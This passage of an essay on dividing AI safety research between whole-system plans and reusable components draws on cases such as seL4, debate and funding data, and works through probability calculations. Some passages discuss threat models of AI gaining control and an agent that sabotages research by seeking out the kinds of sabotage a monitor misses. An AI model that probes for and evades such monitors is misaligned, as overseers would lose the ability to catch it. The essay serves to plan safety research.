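He was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had criticized people worried about AI catastrophe for rejecting the safety practices of other engineering fields. Achiam wanted researchers to write a specification, hundreds of pages long, that would set out how a system should behave and how much error is acceptable in each area of application.

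Byrnes replied that the most valuable AI systems would do jobs that nobody can specify. In 1994 nobody knew how to run a modern cloud computing business, including Jeff Bezos, whose company later built one. An AI system that could do what Bezos did would be valuable because it could work out such things for itself. Byrnes considered the objection that a specification need only list what the system mustn't do, such as break the law. He answered that a capable system would find loopholes in any such list, and that if developers knew how to make it follow the spirit of the list, they could replace the list with "Don't do bad things."

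Achiam's proposal works for the narrower systems among the five cases, because people can write down what a kernel must do and much of what a power grid must do. Byrnes is right that this doesn't extend to a general-purpose AI system. But he dismisses the long list a little too quickly, since testers can use it to look for bad behaviour even if it doesn't make the system obey.

The cases also show how hard it is to get a system right the first time. The seL4 developers found 160 defects in their kernel before they finished the proof. HACMS engineers repaired their aircraft between rounds of attack. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to correct the definition behind their main theorem, which had limited changes in the conditional probabilities of subclaims instead of each subclaim's overall probability. These people were careful, and their problems were much clearer than the problem of understanding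 an AI system's motives. Their record supports Byrnes's view that developers need to understand a system deeply before they take an irreversible step with it, but it also suggests that developers won't reach that understanding soon.

### Blocking the routes to disaster

Mark Xu proposed a way to choose AI safety research projects without a complete plan. Suppose a bomb is about to explode and you want to prevent injuries. If you reason backward from that goal, you may decide to defuse the bomb, realize you don't know how, and conclude you should take a class. It is more useful to ask how the explosion would hurt people. The timer reaches zero, current flows to the explosive, and pieces of metal fly into people nearby. Stopping any one of these steps is enough, so you could move the people away or shield them.

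Xu applied this to an argument by Richard Ngo. Ngo argued, roughly, that people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, these systems will pursue large-scale goals of their own, the goals won't match what people want, and the systems will therefore gain control of the future. Xu thought strong economic incentives made the first and last steps hard to prevent, so he concentrated on the middle two and derived six research questions, such as which useful tasks don't require a system to pursue goals.

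Whether this helps depends on how many routes to disaster there are. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, blocking one reduces the total risk from about 65% to 61%. Xu compares this to checking ten lines of a thousand-line program and finding no bug. He also warns that people may block a route that was never the real danger. Hendrycks and Mazeika make the related point that tracing accidents back along a single chain of causes leaves out background conditions such as competitive pressure or a poor safety culture.

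HACMS is the closest of the five cases to Xu's proposal, and it went well. The engineers closed off particular routes of attack and a red team looked for others, without a proof that the whole aircraft was secure. They could do this because a computer has a limited number of ways in and the engineers controlled most of them. An AI system that advises millions of people has many more ways to do harm, so blocking a few of them is weaker evidence of safety.

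### What the choice depends on

A top-down plan is a good bet when people can test its riskiest assumption with little effort before they commit to the rest. In AI safety, the finished system usually doesn't exist yet. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which people must prepare for severe risks before they have clear evidence of the capabilities involved. Early tests therefore need a stand-in for the finished system. Humans were good stand-ins for AI debaters, but Barnes and Christiano expected machine-learning experiments or theory to be more useful for the next question, how far to trust what a model has learned from data. ARIA had no stand-in for an international agreement. When a planner can't test an assumption early, it makes sense to choose components that would be worth having even if the assumption failed.

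Bottom-up work is a better bet when many designs would use the component. It is easy to overestimate how many would by counting every design that has the problem the component addresses. MIRI chose logical uncertainty because every realistic reasoner faces it, and the case for seL4 was that almost every computer needs a kernel. But an aircraft engineer can install seL4, while nobody knows how to install a logical inductor in a trained network, which handles logical uncertainty in some way its developers didn't choose. Researchers should also exclude designs for which something simpler works as well, as linear probes did for detecting harmful requests.

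A researcher without a complete design can still do a rough version of this count. Carlsmith suggests aiming for "waystations", such as AI systems that safely do alignment research or a large advance in interpretability. A waystation is a good one if it is clear why reaching it would make the remaining work much easier. By that standard, seL4 is a modest but real advance for anyone who wants to contain an AI agent.

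Components also stay useful longer when the technology around them is stable. Engineers could still use seL4 eight years after its first proof, because processors and aircraft software hadn't changed in ways that made it irrelevant. AI has changed much faster, and MIRI's work suffered as a result. Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that a change of paradigm would reduce the intellectual value of earlier experiments, though they think the experiments would still have improved the field's safety culture. Theories that don't depend on any particular kind of AI are less exposed to such changes, but the ones MIRI developed were too general to apply. Methods for studying networks are probably a better compromise, since researchers can use them today and at least some should carry over to the next model. Perez's quick projects also suit fast change, because little is lost when they go out of date.

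The last condition is whether people can correct mistakes after deployment. If they can, they don't need a complete safety argument in advance, and steady improvement of the kind Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend should work well. Anthropic described an approach of this sort, called Bumpers, in a 2025 post on its alignment science blog. According to the post, existing techniques can probably align early human-level AI systems under good conditions, but nobody will soon be able to predict whether a particular attempt will succeed. Anthropic acknowledges that this approach largely gives up on highly confident arguments for safety.

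That is a reasonable trade only while developers can notice a failure and recover from it. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves say that people may be unable to cope if they lose control of a powerful AI system. Before developers take a step that risks this, someone has to start from the whole system and ask what must be true for it to be safe, even if every component came from bottom-up work.

One project can call for both strategies. A company that runs an AI research agent could contain it with a verified kernel. It makes sense to build the kernel before there is a full plan, because many designs could use it and attackers can test it now. But a kernel can't make the agent's advice safe to act on. For that, the company should begin with the complete safety argument, as Buhl and colleagues did, and test the weakest assumptions first.

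### What five cases can't settle

These five programmes were chosen because they are well documented and each clearly illustrates a risk or a success, so they should not be used to calculate a success rate. The choice of seL4 in particular makes bottom-up work look more successful than a typical case would. Six of the eight verified systems that Fisher and colleagues listed were still research prototypes in 2017. If one of those had been included instead of seL4, verified software would look much more like a collection of components that do not yet have a use.

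The date of the comparison also matters. In 2010 the seL4 proof was finished, but nobody had yet tested it on the drone or the helicopter, so someone comparing research programmes that year couldn't have known how well it would hold up. Agent theory could still prove useful, although the chance seems low while developers keep building large trained networks.

The programmes also had different budgets, deadlines and subjects, and ARIA's changed strategy along the way. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute all of their results to working top-down or bottom-up.

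None of the five cases has yet involved ensuring the safety of an AI system far more capable than people, so they can't show whether errors in such a system could be corrected. Byrnes and the defenders of steady improvement disagree mostly about this. The cases also can't show whether the field lacks good ideas more than it lacks people to carry them out. Perez thinks that question is part of the reason people disagree about his advice.

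A funder could get better evidence on the narrower question of which projects produce something useful. For every alignment grant it made in one year, it could record what the project assumed and what result would count as failure, then check every project five years later, including those nobody has written about.

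## How to calculate a division of effort

A researcher can roughly estimate the value of testing risky assumptions early and of preferring components that many designs would use. These estimates show which considerations matter a lot and which hardly matter, though they aren't enough to set a budget.

### When a plan needs every component

Imagine a laboratory that wants an AI agent to do research without close supervision. Its plan needs five components: a sandbox that confines the agent, a monitor that notices sabotage, a way for people to judge the agent's advice, a safety test the agent can't recognize, and a reliable way to shut the agent down. The lab gives each component an 80% chance of being ready on time. If these chances are independent, the chance that all five are ready is their product:

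0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

So a plan can be likely to fail even when each of its components is likely to succeed. With ten such components, the plan would have an 11% chance of success. To give the five-component plan an 80% chance, the lab would need each component to be about 96% likely to succeed.

In practice, the components' chances of success are rarely independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that developers switch to a new kind of AI and all five components fail together, and that otherwise each component has an 8 in 9 chance of success. Each still has an 80% chance overall, but the plan's chance rises to 50% because the failures are more likely to happen together. If the components always succeeded or failed together, the plan's chance would be 80%.

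Correlation can also hurt the plan. If all five components need the same few engineers, finishing one may mean neglecting another. In the worst case, exactly one component always fails, and the plan never works. So if each component has an 80% chance of success, the plan's chance could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. To narrow that range, the lab has to ask what could make several components fail together.

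The product gives the chance that the plan works as written, which is lower than the chance that the project ends well. Debate would have counted as a failure in December 2020 by this calculation, but researchers later repaired it.

### Which assumption to test first

Suppose the lab examines three of its assumptions more closely and makes a separate estimate for each. If any assumption turns out to be false, the lab will drop the plan and skip the remaining tests.

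| Assumption | Time to test | Chance it is false | Time ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sandbox confines the agent. | 1 month | 0.1 | 10 |
| The monitor notices sabotage. | 2 months | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| People can judge the agent's advice. | 3 months | 0.6 | 5 |

It is tempting to start with the sandbox, because that test is quick and will probably go well. The lab then spends one month on the sandbox, goes on to the monitor 90% of the time, and reaches the judges 63% of the time. Testing takes this long on average:

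1 + (0.9 × 2) + (0.9 × 0.7 × 3) = 4.69 months

If the lab starts with the judges and ends with the sandbox, the average is lower:

3 + (0.4 × 2) + (0.4 × 0.7 × 1) = 4.08 months

The best order ranks the tests by the time each takes divided by the chance that its assumption is false, smallest first. If two neighbouring tests, A and B, take times t and have chances of failure p, running A first takes t(A) + (1 − p(A)) × t(B) on average, because B is needed only if A passes. Running B first takes t(B) + (1 − p(B)) × t(A). The first total is smaller exactly when t(A)/p(A) is smaller than t(B)/p(B). Any order that breaks this rule contains two neighbours in the wrong order, and swapping them saves time on average.

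Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, gives other researchers much the same advice in *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018). He used to do the easy parts of a project first, then often found that the hard part was impossible and the easy parts were useless without it. He made little progress for over a year. After he began starting with the task that would give him the most information per unit of time, he finished a project every four months on average, though he had also changed other habits.

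He shows that the best order can depend on when a failure becomes visible. In his example, an easy task takes 30 minutes and works 90% of the time, while a hard one takes four hours and works 40% of the time. If failures appear only at the end of a task, the easy one should go first. Its 10% chance of failure saves an average of 24 minutes of work on the hard task, while starting with the hard task would save an average of only 18 minutes. If a failure can appear at any moment, the researcher should start with the task that has the higher failure rate, calculated as −ln(chance of success) divided by the task's length. The hard task should then go first, because its rate is slightly higher, at about 0.23 failures per hour compared with 0.21 for the easy task.

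In the lab's case, good ordering saved only about 13%, because the three tests were of similar length. It saves much more when the choice is between running a test and starting to build. Suppose the monitor would take ten months to build, a two-week trial could show whether people can judge the agent's advice, and there is an even chance that they can. Building first and running the trial afterwards always takes ten and a half months, while running the trial first takes five and a half on average.

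Steinhardt calls such a trial de-risking, and he recommends doing it for every part of a project before finishing any of them. One of his methods is to build a prototype that replaces a difficult component with a shortcut, such as looking up the right answers, to see how well the rest could possibly work. Barnes and Christiano did something similar by having people play the AI debaters. Steinhardt also recommends comparing any complicated method with a simple one early. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached the same view after its linear probes beat sparse autoencoders.

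The ordering rule puts assumptions that nobody can test at the end of the queue, however likely they are to be false, because the cost of testing them is in effect infinite. ARIA's hoped-for agreement on gatekeepers was one such assumption. The rule still gives the right order for the tests, but a plan that passes all of them may be left with a large risk from the assumptions that nobody could test.

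A failed test may also rule out less than it seems to. Steinhardt points out that a researcher who says "I tried X and it didn't work" has often tried about 0.1% of the ways to do X. He wants an explanation of the failure that would apply to the other versions. Barnes and Christiano had such an explanation for obfuscated arguments, so they could say which kinds of debate would have the same problem.

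### Components that several plans could use

Suppose the lab could build a monitor that would fit any of three plans for safe AI, and that each plan has a 20% chance of being the one somebody uses, independently of the others. Nobody needs the monitor if all three plans go unused, which happens with probability 0.8³, or 0.51. The chance that somebody needs it is therefore

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

A component that fits only one of the plans has a 20% chance of being needed. All else equal, it would have to be about two and a half times as valuable to be an equally good investment.

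Shared causes of failure do harm here. If all three plans depend on the same kind of AI becoming dominant, they will be used together or not at all, and the chance that at least one is used drops back to 20%. Counting plans is therefore useful only if their assumptions differ. Three versions of debate, for example, are closer to one plan than to three.

The lab could also wait until it knows which plan it will use. Let p be the chance that somebody needs the component, C the cost of building it, and D the extra cost of not having it ready when the need appears. Building now costs C for certain. Waiting costs C + D, but only with probability p. Building now is better when

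D/C > (1 − p)/p

For the monitor that fits three plans, the right-hand side is about 1.05, so the lab should build it now if a delay would do slightly more damage than the work costs. For a monitor that fits one plan, the delay would have to do four times as much damage. This is why bottom-up work makes more sense close to a deadline, or when the component takes years and nobody can speed it up later, as with a proof like seL4's.

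Waiting has another advantage that the formula leaves out. Steinhardt notes that researchers who wait to build a tool learn more about what it should do, though they have less time to use it.

### Splitting a budget between design and components

Economists often use a simple formula for things that need two ingredients. Let x be the amount spent on designing the whole system and y the amount spent on components, and suppose that

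chance of success ∝ xᵃ × yᵇ

The exponents measure how much each kind of spending helps. If a is 0.2, spending 1% more on design raises the chance of success by about 0.2%. With a fixed total, the best split is the one where moving a pound from one side to the other makes no difference, and this happens when a/x = b/y. The best share for design is then

x/(x + y) = a/(a + b)

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, design should get a quarter of the money. Small departures from that share make little difference, so whether to do any design work matters much more than whether it gets 20% or 30% of the budget. A lab with these exponents would still have 90% of the best achievable chance of success if it gave design half its budget, and 93% if it gave design a tenth, but only 62% if it gave design 1%.

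This formula assumes that components are worthless unless the whole plan works. Components such as seL4 are useful anyway, which calls for an additional term:

total value = xᵃ × yᵇ + v × y

Here v is the value of a unit of component work even if the plan fails. With the same exponents, if spending the whole budget on components would by itself produce half as much value as the best version of the plan, the best share for design falls from 25% to about 16%. If it would produce as much value as the plan, the share falls to about 12%. The share never reaches zero in this model, because the first small amount of design work always adds more value than the component work it replaces.

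Designs can also have value of their own, as the safety case sketch for debate does. Adding a term for this value would bring design's share of effort back up.

### What software and weapons projects found

In software engineering, Barry Boehm and Richard Turner estimated how much of a project's effort should go into architecture (deciding on the main parts and how they connect) and into settling the biggest risks before most of the programming begins. More of this early work leaves less time for programming but reduces rework later. The best amount minimizes the total time spent on early work and rework. Gulati (2021), in *How much time should you spend on Software Architecture?*, reads their chart as showing that this share should be about 5% for a project of 10,000 lines of code, 20% for 100,000 lines and 40% for ten million.

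The estimate comes from *The ROI of systems engineering* (Boehm, Valerdi and Honour, 2008), which used a database of 161 software projects to compare the costs of projects with minimal and very thorough architecture work, after adjusting for other influences on cost. The difference in cost was 18% for small projects and 92% for very large ones. A small program has few connections between its parts, and a programmer who gets one wrong can fix it in an afternoon.

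On a large project, a few mistakes can cause most of the damage. In the data behind an earlier version of that paper, *The ROI of Systems Engineering*, 20% of the defects caused 80% of the cost of rework, mainly because of poor architecture and unresolved risks. One team built its network software for the normal case and discovered during the final system tests that the design couldn't take over when a processor failed. Another assumed that almost all messages would be short, and later had to handle some with over a million characters. Somebody could have checked both feasibility assumptions on paper. According to O'Reilly's *How Much Architecting Is Enough?*, studies by several companies in the 1970s found that a change after delivery cost about 100 times as much as the same change while people were still writing the requirements.

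The project that prompted the analysis had a timetable problem much like ARIA's. O'Reilly's *So How Much Architecting Is Enough?* describes a system of more than ten million lines of code whose managers wanted to get their suppliers working quickly. If they hired the suppliers before settling the architecture, the parts might not fit together, but if they took too long over the architecture, the suppliers wouldn't have time to build anything.

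The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, reported in 2006 on how much weapons programmes' development costs had grown over their first full estimates. The average growth was about 5% in programmes whose critical technologies had been shown to work before development began, and about 35% in programmes whose technologies had not. Part of that gap is probably due to ambition, since the more ambitious programmes are the ones that need new technology. But it is also what one would expect if managers commit to a design before finding out whether anyone can build its components.

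AI safety researchers can't simply copy the 40%. The figure comes from software whose requirements people could mostly write down, and "architecture" in these studies includes testing risky parts as well as drawing diagrams. The trend is more useful than any one number. The more the parts depend on each other, and the harder it is to correct a mistake late, the more effort should go into the whole before people build the parts. A safety argument for a very capable AI system is closer to a program of ten million lines than to one of ten thousand in both respects.

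### Comparing the failures a design allows with the failures people measure

Once a design exists and some of its components work, a lab can decide where to direct effort next by comparing how often each part fails with how often the design allows it to fail. The lab should work on the part whose measured failure rate exceeds the allowed rate by the most, unless closing that gap would take an unusual amount of effort.

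*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) shows how to do this for the part of a self-driving car that recognizes other vehicles. Working top-down, engineers divide the acceptable chance of a crash, or "risk budget", among the hazards and then among the conditions that make each hazard worse, until every piece of the recognition software has a limit it must meet. Working bottom-up, they measure the software and use the same equations to calculate the overall risk.

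Salay and colleagues use the example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle. A detector checks for the vehicle ten times a second. The car's software keeps tracking a vehicle for a short time after the detector loses it, so by their calculation the detector has to miss the vehicle at least 14 times, out of at most 55 chances, to cause a crash. They tested ordinary and crowded scenes separately because they expected crowding to cause more misses.

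| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate, with 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Contribution to the risk per approach | 1.1 in 100,000 | 8.9 in 100,000 |

Crowded scenes contribute about 89% of the calculated risk, although they make up only about 3.5% of the data. The detector did slightly better in crowds than elsewhere, but an engineer who looked only at the bottom row might buy one that copes better with crowds. The contribution is high because a miss rate measured on only 67 images could be well off by chance, and requiring 14 misses turns a small difference in the miss rate into a huge difference in the calculated risk.

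Salay and colleagues didn't set a target, so suppose the car's designers allow 2 in 100,000 for this hazard and divide it equally between the two kinds of scene. Ordinary scenes would exceed their share by 0.1 in 100,000, and crowded scenes by 7.9. If the engineers tested another 1,412 crowded images without changing the detector and found the same miss rate, the upper bound on that rate would fall to 5.9%. The contribution from crowded scenes would then fall to about 0.01 in 100,000, and the total to about 1.1, which is within the target.

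The calculation treats each miss as independent of the last, a serious weakness that Salay and colleagues acknowledge. This assumption is reasonable for typical cars, but if the detector misses an oddly shaped car once, it will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in 1,000 had a shape that the detector never recognized, the risk would be at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the total in the table. Further tests on typical cars would not reveal this problem.

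An AI lab could use the same method for a monitor that watches an agent's work, and it would have to worry even more about independence. Cars don't try to avoid detection, but an agent that wanted to sabotage research might look for the kinds of sabotage the monitor always misses. A low average miss rate would therefore be weak evidence that the monitor would catch such an agent.

### Several attempts at once

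A lab that doubts whether it can build a component can try several approaches. The earlier plan needs five components, each with an 80% chance of working. If the lab runs two independent projects for each component and needs only one of them to work, each component's chance rises to 96% and the plan's chance rises from 33% to 82%. If the lab instead spent the same money on two entirely separate plans, the chance that at least one worked would be only 55%. Duplicating components is better because the lab can replace a failed component with its duplicate, provided that the parts are interchangeable.

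The economist Richard Nelson studied this question for the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), he concluded that parallel projects are most clearly worthwhile when the desired advance is large, the best approach is very uncertain, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells and extends an example from Nelson's 1961 paper on the subject.

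The Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then show whether the design is easy or hard to develop. An easy design needs another $50 million and 20 months, while a hard one needs another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being easy. The Air Force develops an easy design if it has found one, and otherwise a hard one. Nelson assumed that each month of delay costs the equivalent of $1 million.

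| Strategy | Average cost | Average time | Cost including delay | Chance of finishing within 50 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m | 40% |
| Two at once | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m | 64% |
| Three at once | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m | 78% |
| Four at once | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140.4m | 87% |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4m | 65.7 months | $146.1m | 40% |

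Two prototypes cost less than one, even before counting the delay, because the second often saves the Air Force from developing a hard design. Building three is best at the price Nelson put on delay. Scherer added the strategy in the last row, in which the Air Force builds another prototype only if the previous design turned out to be hard. This strategy has the lowest cost in the table but takes the longest, so it beats building two at once only if a month of delay costs less than about $510,000.

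The last column, which follows from the same assumptions, matters most for AI safety. A fighter is still useful if it arrives a year late, but a safety method may be worth very little if it arrives after developers have deployed the system it was meant for. With a firm deadline of 50 months, trying designs one after another is no better than having a single prototype.

Very uncertain work can require many projects. In one of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5% chance of success and the funder wants a 95% chance of at least one success. The cheapest schedule over six periods starts with six projects and rises to 17, for a total of 60 if none succeeds earlier. He also found that funders should run more projects in sequence if finished projects teach people how to do the next one, and more at once if teams learn from each other while their projects are running.

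All of this depends on the attempts failing for different reasons. Sixty projects by people who trained together and share one idea about how AI will work may together have nearly the same chance of success as one project.

### Doing the work now or later

Research effort also has to be divided over time. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival, set out the main considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). His reason for waiting is that it is hard to see far ahead, so somebody who works on a distant problem may pick the wrong problem or approach, or do something that others would have done anyway with better tools. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

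Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, changing course sooner saves more effort. Training and better organization bring benefits for longer if they happen early. An hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord also included research that has to go through many stages in order, but he was least sure about this, because his examples from business needed a head start of at most a couple of years.

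Nearsightedness seems a fair description of what went wrong with MIRI's agent theory, but basic mathematics also clearly can't be rushed at the end. A funder who took Ord's advice in 2014 would probably have paid for people to learn several kinds of mathematics and machine learning, then waited to see which they needed.

Ord assumed at the time that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. His *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) gives a median date of 2038 for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if misaligned. His 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. The case for postponing specific research is much weaker now, because the date is closer and researchers can study systems that may resemble the ones they are worried about.

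His forecast also implies roughly how much more valuable a slow project must be to justify choosing it over a quick one. On his numbers, a three-year project has about a 90% chance of finishing before such AI arrives, and a twelve-year project has about a 50% chance, so the slow project must be about 1.8 times as valuable if it finishes. Foundational research or starting a new field can easily meet that requirement, and Ord argues that such work can return many times the effort put into it if AI comes late. He worries that people already working on AI safety may be counting on an early date, not just preparing for the possibility. He still accepts that work for an early date has advantages, and Wiblin's summary of a later interview with him lists two: such work is more concrete and more neglected.

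The exchange rate depends on whose forecast is used. Ord's essay also describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, of when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo gives a 24% chance that this happens after the US presidential term that ends in January 2037. If someone accepts that forecast and thinks research must be finished by the time such AI arrives, a twelve-year project would have to be about twice as valuable again.

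### How far to trust the inputs

The arithmetic is much more reliable than its inputs. If each of the imaginary lab's five components has a 70% chance of working instead of 80%, the whole plan has a 17% chance. If each has a 90% chance, the plan has a 59% chance. Few people could defend an estimate of 80% against somebody who said 70% or 90%, especially for a component that nobody has built.

Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an older interview with Owen Cotton-Barratt, describes his colleague Max Dalton's mathematical model of how extra money and people turn into progress on AI safety. The model suited technical projects better than work on strategy or ethics, whose effects are harder to quantify. The interview also names two unknown inputs: when advanced AI would arrive and what it would be built from. In its example, researchers spend years making neural networks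 safe and then find that advanced AI works in another way. That particular worry looks smaller today, but funders still don't have either input.

In some sciences, people can estimate these quantities from records. *Exploit or Explore?* examines how structural biology laboratories divided their effort among more than 300,000 projects, each an attempt to find the three-dimensional shape of a molecule. The records cover about a million experimental trials and show whether each attempt produced a structure. That was enough data to simulate what would have happened if the labs had never tried unfamiliar projects, and in the simulation their output fell substantially. AI safety has had a few hundred projects at most in any one area, and people still disagree about whether some of the finished ones succeeded, so nobody can estimate the exponents a and b from them.

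Nelson thought his own model was much too crude to give reliable quantitative answers and offered it as a way of thinking about the problem, which is probably how all of these calculations should be used. Calculations that only rank the options are more reliable than those that predict an outcome. In the lab's list of tests, checking whether people can judge the agent's advice should come first as long as the assumption that they can has more than a 45% chance of being false. The lab estimated that chance at 60%, so this test would still come first if the estimate were almost 15 percentage points too high.

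## How laboratories and funders divide the work

A funder who can't estimate any project's chance of success can still avoid paying for projects that all depend on the same guess. Krakovna (2017) recommended this approach in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*. Nobody knew what advanced AI would be like, so she wanted teams to start from different assumptions about it. She considered a line of research worth supporting if it helped cover the range of reasonable assumptions, even though some of the work would turn out to be useless.

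Researchers disagree about whether future AI will resemble present AI. If it does, experiments on current systems should reveal some of the problems of future ones. Otherwise, researchers have more reason to derive safety properties from first principles or look for alternative designs. They also disagree about whether a safe system should be a single agent or many separately trained parts that check each other. Krakovna thought too few people were working on modular systems.

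Her test can justify research that a funder doesn't expect to succeed. MIRI's work was controversial, but she considered it quite useful because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. She also liked the idea of a lottery among grant proposals that had passed a quality check, because it would limit how much the reviewers' shared tastes could narrow the range of research.

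A funder can support both strategies without covering different assumptions about what AI will be like. Debate is top-down and sparse autoencoders are bottom-up, but researchers developed both for trained networks. A funder who paid for only those two would still be betting heavily that advanced AI will be built from trained networks.

In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) asked 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024 what they expected the first human-level AI to look like. Seven expected roughly a language model with some modifications, and four expected something quite different. Two of the seven wanted to concentrate on language models however likely they were to lead to human-level AI, because researchers can already study them, unlike kinds of AI that don't exist yet. The sample wasn't representative, and nobody from MIRI took part. Progress since then has supported the seven's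 expectation but hasn't settled the question.

### When spreading the money goes wrong

The main objection to a portfolio is that it can leave every project too small to succeed. Suppose a funder can pay for 60 person-years of work and has ten proposals. Each needs 20 person-years to produce anything useful, which is about what the seL4 proof took. If the funder divides the money equally, each team gets six person-years and none finishes. If it fully funds three proposals, each with an independent 30% chance of success, there is a 66% chance that at least one will work.

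This is a good objection to spreading money across large projects, but it hardly applies to small ones. Ethan Perez's first experiments on an idea take about a day, and a funder could pay for hundreds of those without leaving any of them short of money. It makes sense to support many cheap tests based on different assumptions and then commit fully to the few that go well.

A small funder can also put all its money into one project if other funders are paying for projects based on the other assumptions. It has to know what those funders support.

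### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic divides its own research according to how hard it might be to make advanced AI safe. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios:

| Scenario | What would be true | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques, such as training with human feedback, are already largely sufficient. | Help people benefit from AI sooner, and perhaps turn to misuse and social disruption. |
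| Intermediate | A catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. | Identify the risks, and find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems. |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people. | Collect evidence of this and raise the alarm, so that institutions can prevent its development. |

Anthropic aimed mainly at the intermediate scenarios, where it thought research would make the most difference. At the easier end, it expected to make progress by refining methods like Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written set of principles. At the harder end, it thought mechanistic interpretability was the most promising approach. Anthropic didn't put probabilities on the scenarios.

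Research that measures how safe a system is would be useful in all three cases. It could show that a system is safe, check that the remaining risk is low, or convince other people that the danger is real. It resembles the monitor in the earlier calculation, which fitted three different plans, and it is probably the strongest part of Anthropic's scheme.

The scheme's weakness is that people may not be able to tell which scenario they are in. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until somebody builds very powerful AI. It therefore said that people should act as if they might be in a pessimistic scenario unless they have enough evidence that they aren't. That is sensible, but a company could agree and carry on as before, because the scenarios alone don't determine which test results should change its plans.

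Anthropic's approach was mostly bottom-up. It believed that "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless", and it treated its research plans as short-term bets. Scenarios helped it choose components without committing to a design.

Anthropic still had the 2023 text on its website in July 2026. Later that year it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for new frontier models by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report based partly on TechCrunch, Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any safety incident. In the 2023 scheme, halting AI progress while safety research catches up belongs to a "near-pessimistic" scenario. A six-week delay is far short of such a halt, and it doesn't show that Anthropic thinks it is in that scenario.

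### Where the people and money are

Nobody has published a full account of spending by research agenda, but there are partial counts. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found that the three largest categories of technical work were language-model safety, interpretability, and a miscellaneous category of mostly experimental research, including scalable oversight and defences against jailbreaks. It estimates that the number of technical organizations grew by 24% a year and their full-time staff by 21%.

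If both rates held, the average organization would shrink by about 2.4% a year. That is slight evidence that staff are being spread more thinly, but it could also just reflect a growing field, since new organizations usually start small. In policy, governance and advocacy, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted 45 organizations with the equivalent of 489 full-time staff, or about 11 each.

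*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives a more detailed count of papers from AI companies. It found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into categories by topic. The last column of the table below, which is not from that paper, roughly sorts the categories by strategy. A category is top-down if the work starts from a way to build or train a whole safe system, and bottom-up if the work produces a tool, test or improvement that many systems could use.

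| Category | Papers | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | Mixed |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Bottom-up |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Bottom-up |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Bottom-up |
| Power-seeking, honesty, unlearning and deliberately misaligned models | 9 | Bottom-up |
| Safety by design, including formal proofs | 2 | Top-down |

The human-feedback category is mixed because it includes debate and amplification, which are complete training plans, along with improvements to existing training. Depending on how many of its 31 papers are top-down, bottom-up work made up between 59% and 98% of the total, which is a majority under this rule even at the low end.

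These figures are over two years old and exclude research the companies didn't publish. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned, a subject on which the UK AI Security Institute now has a team. They expected companies to continue to have little incentive to research safety by design, deliberately misaligned models, and the risks of many AI systems interacting. Outside funders should look at those gaps, but should fund research on them only if it is promising.

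The available figures from funders cover individual programmes. ARIA gave Safeguarded AI £59 million. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million, about what MIRI spent in the year it spent the most, to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which supports independent research. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes a separate Challenge Fund that offers academics and non-profits grants of up to £200,000.

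A grant of that size pays for far less than 20 person-years of work. But the Institute wants to break alignment into smaller problems and then fund a planned set of them. This partly answers the objection about spreading resources too thinly, since £200,000 may be enough for one theorem or experiment already separated from a larger problem. The results will add up only if the pieces fit together, so the Institute also has to keep paying people to work on the whole problem.

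Grants and salaries also do not include the cost of running safety components. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its agents takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. For a company with very large training runs, a single monitor could easily cost more to run than to invent.

### A shared list of priorities

In April 2025, more than 100 people met in Singapore to discuss a list of research priorities, which became the *Singapore Consensus*. The organizers had drafted the list from existing agendas, including those of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and revised it after several rounds of comments. The *Singapore Consensus* divides the priorities into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening once a system exists.

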